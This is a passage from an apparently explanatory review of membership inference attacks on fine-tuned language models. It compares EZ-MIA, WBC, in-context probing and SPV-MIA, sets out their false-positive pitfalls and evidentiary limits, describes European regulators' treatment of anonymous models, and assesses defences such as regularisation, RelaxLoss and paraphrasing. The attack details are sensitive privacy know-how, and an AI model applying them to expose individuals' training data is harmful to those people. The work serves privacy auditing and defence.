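| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
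| GPT-2-XL | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA cut the TPR at an FPR of 1% by a factor of 55 on GPT-2 but only about 6 on Llama-2. LoRA's protection also depends on the text. On short news items, EZ-MIA found 46.7% of the training examples of the Llama-2 model trained with LoRA, a larger share than it found for the fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

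Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size. But for the two larger models, they used the same learning rate and three epochs for both methods, and LoRA often needs a higher learning rate to learn as much. Part of the difference could come from the LoRA models having learned less from the articles.

Chen and colleagues varied the rank, which is the number of values each of LoRA's corrections passes through. It was 8 in the RoBERTa experiments on hateful tweets. This table gives WBC's results on Pythia-2.8B and the synthetic lessons:

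| Fine-tuning | Share of weights trained | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.75% | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.38% | 0.698 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.19% | 0.634 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.09% | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

As the LoRA rank decreased, leakage fell steadily and perplexity rose. The perplexities appear to be measured on the training texts, because the figure for full fine-tuning matches the one Chen and colleagues report for members elsewhere. A model that memorises less will predict its training texts less well, so LoRA probably reduces quality on new text by less than the table suggests.

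*LoRA-Leak* reached AUCs of up to 0.72 against a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, using comparisons averaged over the whole text. The later AUCs of 0.77 to 0.96 on the same base model suggest that averaging can miss much of the membership information that LoRA fine-tuning leaks, though the datasets and training differed.

### Attacks that do without the original base model

An attacker who does not know the base model could substitute a similar one, but the attack would work less well. With Pythia-1.4B in place of Pythia-2.8B, WBC's AUC on the lessons fell from 0.837 to 0.774. With GPT-J, which has a different design, it fell to 0.673, slightly below the 0.685 for averaging. EZ-MIA's AUC against GPT-2-XL fell from 0.895 to 0.789 when a small model related to GPT-2 replaced the base model.

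In-context probing needs only the target model. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, observe that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. They briefly trained a model that had been fine-tuned on medical questions and answers on a further 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on the members and 0.368 on the non-members.

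An outsider cannot train the target, but can put an example in the prompt and see how much it helps. If *x* is a question, *y* its answer and *C* the added example, the score for one example is

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*)

The attacker tries several examples and keeps the lowest score. If an answer has a log-probability of −80 alone and the best example raises it to −78, the score is −2, which suggests a member, whereas a rise to −60 gives a score of −20, which suggests a non-member. The examples can be similar question-and-answer pairs from public data, or altered copies of the answer itself. Copies with roughly 30% to 70% of the tokens masked worked best, because lighter masking reveals the answer and heavier masking leaves too little to help.

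The version with altered copies had an AUC of 0.942 and a TPR of 17.2% at an FPR of 1% against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on the medical questions. Averaging the change from the base model gave an AUC of 0.796 and a TPR of 1.8%. The test used about 500 non-members, so an FPR of 1% allows only about five false positives. The attack performed worse on models that make poor use of examples in a prompt. It scores an answer given a question, so it would suit a Reddit comment with its parent post better than a stand-alone tweet.

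The same study found that, with a constant learning rate, the texts the model saw last were the most exposed, because less training followed to overwrite their effect.

SPV-MIA addresses the lack of suitable reference data by generating it with the target model. The attacker prompts the target with short openings, collects the continuations, and fine-tunes a reference model on them. The reference model then picks up the style of the private data, which the base model lacks. The attacker applies Fu and colleagues' test for a probability peak to both models, averaging over several pairs of altered texts, and looks for texts whose peak is sharper under the target than under the reference. Wu and Cao point out that if the generated text contains too much of the training data, the reference model will also learn from the members, and the difference between the models will shrink. Training a reference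 model may also be unnecessary. In EZ-MIA, Ilić and colleagues got an AUC of 0.891 with a reference built from the target's output and 0.895 with the untouched base model.

### What the attacker needs, and where it is available

| Attack | Other models needed | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| EZ-MIA | Base model | 1 on the target, 1 on the base model |
| WBC | Base model | 1 on the target, 1 on the base model |
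| In-context probing | None with masked copies | 6 or 11 on the target by default |
| SPV-MIA | Reference model trained on the target's output | About 42 in total |

All four attacks need the target model's probability for each token of a text the attacker supplies. EZ-MIA also needs to know whether each token was the target's top prediction. An interface that reports probabilities only for text the model generates does not directly provide either.

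Someone who downloads a published fine-tuned model and its base model can calculate all the scores the attack needs. Chen and colleagues also point out that vLLM, widely used software for running models on a server, has a setting that returns probabilities for the prompt's tokens. Whether an outsider can use that setting depends on how the operator has configured the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is impractical in many real situations because it needs scores from two models.

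Lu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the interfaces for Gemini and Grok provided token probabilities, while those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models returned only text. They adapted their attack to targets that return only predicted tokens by estimating the missing probabilities from how close in meaning the predicted tokens are to the actual ones. This version had an AUC of 0.914 on the medical questions. They do not report its TPR at a low FPR, so it is unclear whether it could support a claim about one person's text.

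### Do the results carry over to short posts?

A typical tweet or short Reddit comment has 10 to 50 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting 512-token texts to as few as 64 tokens.

| Tokens | WBC: AUC | WBC: TPR at 1% FPR | Averaging: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.606 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 512 | 0.833 | 13.5% | 3.7% |

At 64 tokens, WBC identified few members and averaging identified no more than guessing would. Most of the improvement came by 384 tokens, when WBC's AUC was 0.825.

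Extrapolating from 0.606 at 64 tokens, WBC's AUC would be roughly 0.59 for a 50-token post and 0.54 for a 10-token one. These estimates assume that evidence adds up across tokens as it does across independent comments, with the separation between members and non-members proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. They may be slightly high, because the same rule applied to the 512-token result gives 0.63 at 64 tokens, compared with the measured 0.606. A 10-token post also has room for only five of the ten window sizes.

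EZ-MIA has a different problem with short texts, which is that its ratio can be extreme by chance when there are few error positions. When Ilić and colleagues allowed texts of any length and set the FPR at 10%, the false positives averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. About half the tokens in that test were error positions, which would mean five in a 10-token post. If each change in probability were equally likely to be up or down, all five would be up in one non-member post out of 32. *N* would then be zero, and the attack classifies such a text as a member. The FPR on 10-token posts therefore could not fall below about 3% without some further rule. In practice it would probably be higher, because fine-tuning on tweets makes unseen tweets more probable too. Setting a separate threshold for each length would keep short posts from dominating the false positives, but would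 not provide more evidence of whether a short post was a member.

The length of the texts in EZ-MIA's main tests is also misleading. Ilić and colleagues joined consecutive texts into blocks of exactly 128 tokens for both training and testing, so each news item in a member block followed the same words in the test as in training. If a developer had joined tweets in the same way, someone testing a single tweet would not know which tweets came before it in the training files, and would get less accurate probabilities for its first few words.

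Still, short texts can leak more than the 64-token result suggests. In the experiment on GPT-2 fine-tuned on tweets, averaging the change from the base model gave an AUC of 0.75 and a TPR of 5.7% at an FPR of 1%, even though the tweets were probably all under 64 tokens. Chen and colleagues shortened long texts after training, whereas GPT-2 was trained on whole tweets. The models and training settings also differed. Running EZ-MIA and WBC on that tweet model would most directly test whether they improve on averaging for short posts, but neither team tested tweets.

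## False positives and what a positive result proves

At a false positive rate of 1%, the neighbour attack on GPT-2 identified 7.35% of the training tweets. The proportion of the attack's positive results that are correct depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of tested posts that are in the training data.

If someone tests 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are members, the attack flags about 74 members and 990 non-members, so about 7% of the flagged posts are members. If 50,000 of the posts are members, the same attack on the same model flags 3,675 members and 500 non-members, so 88% of the flagged posts are members.

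Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds of membership after a positive = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

A positive result from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by 7.35, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 7 to 99, and even odds become about 7 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for stricter thresholds.

| FPR | TPR | TPR / FPR | Accusations right if 1% are members | Accusations right if 50% are members |
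|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.35% | 7.35 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1.43% | 14.3 | 13% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 0.28% | 28 | 22% | 97% |

A stricter threshold makes a positive result more reliable, but at the lowest FPR the attack would identify only about three of the 1,000 members, along with ten non-members. For 95% of positive results to be correct when 1% of the posts are members, the TPR has to be about 1,900 times the FPR. To reach that ratio while still identifying 7.35% of members, an attack would need an FPR of about 0.004%.

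Outside the laboratory, the base rate depends on how the tester chose the posts and what else is known about the model. It is low when someone tests every post on a forum in case a developer used a few of them. If a developer has announced that it trained on most of a forum's prize-winning comments, the base rate for those comments is high, and the announcement provides much of the evidence that any one of them was used.

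The calculation also assumes that the FPR is 1% for the posts under test. A tester normally estimates the FPR on other posts that the developer cannot have used, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on which posts the tester chooses.

### When non-members come from another time

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources with a held-out test set. Duan and colleagues took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, so both came from the same sources and period. They chose documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200.

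The five attacks tested were the loss attack, the neighbour attack, comparison with one reference model, dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, and averaging the loss over only the least probable tokens. The table gives AUCs for the largest model, in the version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile.

| Source | Loss | Neighbours | Reference model | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
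| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Hacker News (a technology forum) | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.559 | 0.690 |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on anything except code, whatever the size of the model. Earlier studies of pre-trained models had reported AUCs above 0.7, and Duan and colleagues suspected that the choice of non-members was partly responsible. They kept Wikipedia members from before March 2020 but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The reference attack's AUC against the same 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

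The model was the same, but the newer articles contained names and events that were not in its training data, so it predicted them badly, and the attack was largely detecting their date. To measure the difference, Duan and colleagues calculated what percentage of each non-member's seven-word sequences also occur in the training data. The average was 39.3% for ordinary Wikipedia non-members (32.5% elsewhere in the paper) and 13.9% for the newer articles.

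Differences in subject matter and phrasing between members and non-members can mislead in the same way. When the team kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the loss attack's AUC on scientific papers from arXiv rose from 0.527 to 0.787. They do not recommend testing attacks this way, because it selects the non-members that least resemble the members.

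In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that use only the texts and never query a model. On eight published benchmarks, these classifiers beat the best reported attacks. One benchmark, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2022. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 43.2% of members, checking whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

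A narrow time window reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Another benchmark compares arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. At an FPR of 1%, the blind classifier still did slightly better than the best attack, with a TPR of 2.7% compared to 2.5%. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a template marker for a conference with a deadline that month.

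Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs Are Rushing Nowhere*, reached a similar conclusion with their own word-counting classifier, whose most useful words were mainly years. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), WikiMIA-24, a newer version of the WikiMIA benchmark, probably has the same flaw because it changes the cut-off date but keeps the method of collection.

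Improved attacks have not performed much better on forum text. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.53 on Hacker News both for the loss attack and for an attack that tracks how predictions change along a text. But Hayes and colleagues used LiRA to show that pre-trained models do leak some membership information.

### Why fine-tuned models are different

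Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to the size of the training data and to training for about one pass. In a separate family of models trained on web text, attacks became steadily more successful as the number of passes increased. Fine-tuning usually involves less data and more passes.

When the target is a fine-tuned model, the attacker also has a better reference model, since the public base model often works well. Duan and colleagues struggled to find a good one for Pythia because developers of large models tend to collect the same web pages, and a reference model trained on the members is of little use.

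Differences in date can still make members and non-members hard to compare. Mattern and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on tweets by dividing one collection in two. An outsider who suspects a company of fine-tuning on a forum's posts from 2022 has no such held-out half. The obvious substitutes are posts from 2025, which the company could not have used, but these have different slang, news, hashtags and running jokes.

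Suppose the tester sets a threshold that flags 1% of the 2025 comparison posts, and the attack then flags 7% of the suspect posts. This is not evidence of training if the same threshold would also flag 7% of unused posts from 2022. Comparison posts from another forum would cause a similar error, because fine-tuning on a forum's posts also makes its unused posts more predictable. An easy way to check the comparison is to use a blind classifier, which doesn't query the model. If it can separate the suspect posts from the comparison posts, the comparison is not fair.

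### What counts as the same post

A membership attack tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, but a person usually wants to know whether it was trained on a particular post. On social media, the same text often appears in several posts. If one user writes a joke and 40 others copy it, the model may have been trained on a copy but not on the original post. Someone who deleted a comment may get a positive result because another user quoted it in a reply, even if the developer honoured the deletion.

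Near-copies of training texts are harder to classify. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member text with a random one, then ran the loss attack with a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary non-members. The attack flagged none of the altered texts, although nearly all of each text was in the training data. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, the reference attack flagged 4.0% of the altered arXiv texts and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts, both below the rate for ordinary non-members. A negative result for a reworded post is therefore weak evidence of whether the model learned the original.

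Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks they studied often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They describe an auditor who tells a judge that a company trained on certain sensitive records. The company replies by running the auditor's attack on similar records it did not use, and shows that the attack flags many of those too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can find a memorised group of similar records but cannot reliably identify which of them the developer used.

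The findings may be compatible, because a random token makes a sentence improbable under any language model, while a natural change, such as adding "this!" to a retweet, does not. The error that Rezaei and Liu describe therefore seems more likely for copied posts.

### When the post was in the pre-training data

A post can also reach a fine-tuned model through its base model, whose training data may include public forums. If the base model memorised a post, the fine-tuned model may have a low loss on it even if the company that fine-tuned it never had a copy of the post.

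In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such traces survive fine-tuning. In their membership game, the challenger pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another. The attacker can query only the fine-tuned model and has to decide whether a record was in the pretraining dataset.

The usual attacks on classifiers look at the model's confidence in the correct label, but here that label may no longer exist. A model that first learned to recognise 100 kinds of object might now sort pictures only by breed of pet. Abascal and colleagues therefore used all the probabilities that the model returns, in four steps:

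1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data like the pre-training data.
2. The attacker fine-tunes each shadow model on data like the target's fine-tuning data.
3. The attacker queries the finished shadow models with the record and keeps every probability they return.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the outputs of models that saw the record in pre-training from the outputs of models that did not.

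The attack detected members of the pre-training data in several image classifiers and in two fine-tuned versions of a public language model. It worked even when pre-training had done little to help with the new task. Few outsiders could run it, because it needs data resembling both datasets and enough computing power to repeat both stages of training. But it shows that a positive result against a fine-tuned model may reflect the pre-training data rather than the fine-tuning data.

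Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model helps to show whether it predicts a post well because of fine-tuning. If the base model already predicts the post unusually well, the post was probably in the pre-training data or is a common phrase. The comparison can miss a post that was in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning improved the prediction only slightly.

Overlap between pre-training and fine-tuning data limits the privacy a developer can promise. Abascal and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes another company's model with differential privacy at ε = 0.5. That guarantee covers only the fine-tuning, so a person whose record was also in the pre-training data may still be exposed.

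### Can a positive result serve as evidence?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks cannot support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. To make a convincing case that the developer trained on their post, a writer has to show that the attack would probably not have flagged the post if it had been left out. Measuring that probability means training many models without the post. The writer cannot do this because they do not know what else was in the training data or how the developer trained the model, and they could not afford to repeat the training.

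Testers estimate the false positive rate (FPR) by measuring how often the attack flags other texts that one finished model wasn't trained on. This estimate can differ greatly from the true FPR for a particular post, which is how often the attack would flag that post across models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues show this with an invented example. Suppose that, by chance, half of all models trained without a certain post have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on all other unused posts. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 will see no false positives among the other posts and report an FPR of zero, although the true FPR for the post in question is 50%.

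One response is to compare texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data. Zhang and colleagues object that this can only test texts from around that date. The published cut-off date may also be wrong, and the developer may have scraped the site years earlier, in which case none of the suspect texts are members.

Maini and colleagues proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have seen. Zhang and colleagues reply that a final version differs from a draft in quality, and that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign the real name a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them.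 A viral post would cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

The tester and the developer can both accept a comparison based on text chosen at random. Suppose a user adds a random nine-digit code to a post. Later, the tester measures the model's loss on the post with the real code and with each of 999 other random codes. If the model learned nothing about the real code, that code is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. More generally, if the tester accuses the developer whenever the real code ranks among the lowest *k* of *N* possible codes, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The tester does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

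The same reasoning works without odd-looking codes. A user could write two equally good versions of each post, publish one according to a coin flip, and keep the other private. If the model has learned nothing from the published versions, the two versions of each post are equally likely to have the lower loss. With 20 posts, the chance that the published version has the lower loss at least 16 times is then about 0.6%.

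Both methods fail if other users quote the posts and the developer collects the quotations. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a code in a web page's source, where only automated scrapers are likely to read it, but most social media users cannot do that. The methods also have to be set up before posting, so they cannot help with old posts. A code that appears only once may leave no measurable trace, so a negative result is uninformative.

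Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. A writer can watermark a text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, then test whether the model favours them too. This method suits computer-assisted writing better than ordinary tweets. A writer can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A common rule of thumb is that the passage should be about 50 tokens long, which is longer than many tweets, and the model could still have learned it from a quotation elsewhere.

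The cost of retraining is less of an obstacle for a small fine-tuned model. An expert with the company's dataset and the base model could repeat the fine-tuning 99 times without the post. If the company's model had not been trained on the post either, it would show stronger signs of such training than all 99 others 1% of the time. An expert with the dataset could usually search it for the post, so the method would be useful mainly if the company might have removed the post from its records after training.

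### How European data protection authorities treat the attacks

Developers also run these attacks on their own models. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes such internal audits from claims made by outsiders. A developer knows which records it trained the model on and can hold back comparable ones, so it can measure false positives properly.

European regulators expect developers who call their models anonymous to test them this way. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, answered a request from the Irish authority about whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous models. *Opinion 28/2024* says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge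 each case.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both "insignificant", but it sets no numerical limit. This standard applies to every person in the data and to all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A low average AUC should therefore not be enough, since a few unusual posts can be exposed even when most are safe.

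The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers could test against and document. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one restricted to employees. If a developer cannot show that its measures worked, the authority may find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

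The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria for anonymity, one of which is that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. To count, the inference must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB's example of membership inference is working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Data that fail a criterion need further analysis and are not automatically personal. The draft was open for consultation until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

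The draft suggests checking whether an inference depends on a person's data by comparing the output produced with that person's records to the output produced without them. Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot make this comparison for a large model. A developer can, however, make it for a small fine-tuned model.

Under the draft, an attack does not need to be certain and only has to succeed against one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to single that person out. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all of an organisation's employees, gets only one right with significant confidence, and cannot tell which one. This does not violate the criterion. By the same logic, an attack that flags 74 members and 990 non-members, with no way to tell them apart, would probably not count against a model. If half of the candidates were members,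 88% of the people flagged would be members, and the same attack on the same model might count.

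## Regularisation as a defence

A developer whose audit finds a leak can retrain the model to fit its training posts less closely. Most membership attacks flag texts with unusually low loss, and regularisation raises the loss on training texts. If the model was badly overfitted, regularisation may also lower the loss on new texts, which further narrows the gap between the two. Early stopping, larger batches, LoRA, weight decay, dropout and label smoothing can all work this way.

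### How the standard methods change the loss

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

An L2 penalty discourages a classifier from memorising single tweets far more than from learning common patterns. Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 tweets with a penalty of 0.001 × *w*² for each weight *w*, and one hateful tweet contains a misspelling that appears nowhere else. If learning the misspelling cuts that tweet's loss by 2, the average loss falls by 0.0002, which outweighs the added penalty only if *w* stays below about 0.45. A slur that gives the same help in 500 tweets lowers the average by 0.1, which would justify a weight of up to 10. In fine-tuning, a developer can instead penalise the squared distance from the base model's weights, which limits how far the posts can move the model.

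At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average the same. With *p* = 0.5, a detail stored in a single unit is missing from half of the training steps, so it does less to lower a member's loss. All the units work normally after training.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct label from 1 to 1 − *a* + *a*/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels and *a* is a small number such as 0.1. Each wrong label gets a target of *a*/*K*. With three labels and *a* = 0.1, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, and a perfectly fitted training tweet has an ordinary loss of 0.07 instead of nearly zero.

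Label smoothing should help against a simple loss threshold, but it also gives the attacker a new clue. Training pulls the model's output for every member towards the same probabilities, with the wrong labels exactly equal, and the outputs for unseen tweets probably match them less closely. An attack model could learn to flag 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03 while rejecting 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, Kaya and Dumitraş (2021) tested label smoothing, which developers use to improve accuracy, on image classifiers and found that it consistently increased the risk. HAMP, a defence described in *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), also trains on softened labels, but makes them much less certain to keep the model's confidence low.

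### Measured effects of dropout, L2 and model stacking

Salem and colleagues tested dropout with *p* = 0.5 against an attacker who knew about it and trained the shadow model the same way. On CIFAR-100, the attack's precision fell from 95% to 61% and its true positive rate from 95% to 60%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 22% to 21%. On the 100-label shopping data, precision fell from 89% to 64%. Dropout raised the classifier's accuracy on more than half of the datasets, including from 72% to 83% on the 50-label shopping task. Like Shokri et al.'s moderate L2 penalty, dropout could improve both privacy and accuracy in a badly overfitted model.

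Dropout barely helped on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion messages and the dataset closest to social media. On handwritten digits, the attack that needs no shadow model identified a larger share of members after dropout than before.

Their other defence, model stacking, did work on the newsgroup messages, where it cut the attack's precision and TPR by 28%. The developer splits the training data into three parts. A neural network trains on the first part and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the second. A third model trains on the last part and makes the final prediction from the outputs of the other two. Each record trains only one model, so no record can influence all three. But each model also has less data to learn from, and stacking reduced accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets, including the shopping data.

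*On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy* (Lomurno and Matteucci, 2022) compared L2 regularisation and dropout against DP-SGD by training the same small network on three image datasets. The table shows results for two of these datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10: model accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack AUC | Digits: model accuracy | Digits: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
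| No defence | 66.4% | 0.689 | 99.2% | 0.738 |
| L2 | 64.9% | 0.619 | 99.1% | 0.567 |
| Dropout | 69.2% | 0.571 | 99.6% | 0.614 |
| L2 and dropout | 64.8% | 0.551 | 99.4% | 0.555 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 53.6% | 0.536 | 96.8% | 0.583 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 51.8% | 0.527 | 94.2% | 0.585 |

Across all three datasets, L2 and dropout together lowered the AUC by an average of 0.129, and DP-SGD at ε = 2 lowered it by 0.139. Regularisation lowered accuracy by at most about two points, compared with five to 15 for DP-SGD at ε = 2, which also took 41 to 50 times as long to train.

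Lomurno and Matteucci's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that regularisation often protects better than differential privacy. Their models with ε = 4 leaked slightly more than those with ε = 8 on every dataset, although a smaller ε should reduce leakage, so small differences in AUC probably mean little. They also fixed the number of epochs at the best value for ordinary training, which may not suit DP-SGD. Their attacks used one threshold or one shadow model, and they report only AUC. An unusual image could be badly exposed without changing the AUC much. Long and colleagues could still detect an unusual digit after L2 regularisation had protected most of the others.

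### Training against a simulated attacker

Standard regularisation reduces leakage as a side effect. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, put the attack into the training itself. If *f* is the classifier and *h* is an attack model, the objective is

min over *f* of [ loss(*f*) + λ × max over *h* of *G*(*f*, *h*) ]

*G* measures how well the attack model distinguishes members from a separate set of non-members. If *h* is the attack model's estimate of the probability that a record is a member, *G* is half the average of log *h* over members plus half the average of log(1 − *h*) over non-members. Training alternates between improving the attack model against the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to predict labels well while making that attack model fail. An attack model that can only guess returns 0.5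 for every record, which gives *G* = −0.69.

On the shopping data with 100 labels, Nasr and colleagues' method lowered the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% and the classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.5%. They also tested it on hospital records and images, but not on text. The method needs extra records that the developer keeps out of ordinary training, which is a drawback for someone with only 2,000 labelled tweets.

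RelaxLoss (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) does not use an attack model. The developer picks a target for the average training loss, for example 0.5, and trains normally while the loss is above it. When a batch's loss falls below the target, the method reverses the update in some epochs, which pushes the loss back up. In other epochs it keeps the probability of the correct label but evens out the rest, so that 0.60 (the correct label), 0.39 and 0.01 become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. This protects accuracy by making a wrong label less likely to overtake the right one. In the paper's tests on images, hospital records and shopping histories, RelaxLoss resisted a wide range of attacks without lowering accuracy, and sometimes raised it.

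RelaxLoss controls the average training loss, but an attacker can look at single records. Suppose members and non-members both have an average loss of 0.5, but one unusual tweet would have a loss of 4 if the model had never trained on it. For an attacker using LiRA, a loss of 0.5 on that tweet is strong evidence of membership.

In *Privacy Regularization*, Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021) trained next-word models on emails and Reddit comments with an added penalty for revealing the author. In one version, a second network predicts who wrote a text from the language model's internal state, and the language model learns to make that prediction fail. In the other, the penalty grows when the model's internal states are more similar for two texts by the same author than for texts by different authors. The researchers report that, compared with differential privacy, this approach gives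 a better trade-off between privacy and prediction quality, trains faster, and treats under-represented users more evenly.

This defence seems well suited to countering the user-level attacks on Reddit, which exploit what a person's comments have in common. But the team measured how easily an attacker could extract training text, so the defence's effect on membership inference is unknown.

### Rewriting the posts that a model memorises

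*SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text instead of the training objective. The method has four steps, and the last three repeat in every epoch.

1. The model trains once on all the original texts.
2. The developer measures its average loss on held-out texts and selects every training text with a lower loss than that.
3. Another language model paraphrases the selected texts. By default, it keeps the first half of each and rewrites the second.
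4. Training continues on the paraphrases together with the texts that the developer did not select.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three epochs on 1,000 texts from each of six sources, including Hacker News, and ran ten attacks. On Hacker News, SOFT lowered the attacks' average AUC from 0.808 to 0.519 and their average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 34.7% to 1.5%. On scientific papers, perplexity was 7% higher with SOFT (10.49) than after ordinary fine-tuning (9.78). The base model's perplexity was 12.26, so SOFT lost more than a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning.

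*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) undermined these results by finding errors in the code that the SOFT team had released. The code saved only part of the fine-tuned model, so the attacks ran on the original base model, which had no fine-tuning data to reveal. With the faulty code, Ertan and colleagues reproduced SOFT's near-perfect protection. They could not reproduce the high attack scores for the undefended model, and it is unclear how the SOFT team obtained them.

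They then corrected the code and tested SOFT alongside SAGE, their own paraphrasing method. SAGE rewrites all the ordinary prose in every training text and chooses paraphrases that keep the meaning but share few words with the original. A stricter version of SAGE also removes names, numbers and dates. The table shows TPRs at an FPR of 1% for Llama-3.2-3B after full fine-tuning on Hacker News. The ranges cover results from the different language models that wrote the SAGE paraphrases.

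| Training text | Average of eight attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 100% |
| SOFT, corrected code | 86% | 90% |
| SAGE | 40–45% | 96–98% |
| SAGE without names, numbers and dates | 8–13% | 31–45% |

With the corrected code, SOFT hardly protected the posts. The strongest attack found about 90% of members in all five collections that Ertan and colleagues used. SAGE looks much better on average, but a real attacker would choose the strongest attack, and against that attack SAGE did worse than SOFT on Hacker News. Paraphrasing was more effective when combined with LoRA. The attack that compares the target with a reference model found 12.2% of members when the target was trained on the original Hacker News text and 3.2% when it was trained on SAGE's version.

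Two attack papers also report that SOFT works. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the AUC of their window-based attack, WBC, from 0.837 to 0.494 on synthetic lessons without raising perplexity. For SAMA, the attack on diffusion language models, Chen and colleagues report that it lowered the AUC from 0.850 to 0.499 on scientific papers. Running an attack on the base model by mistake would also give an AUC close to 0.5, so both tests need repeating with code known to be correct.

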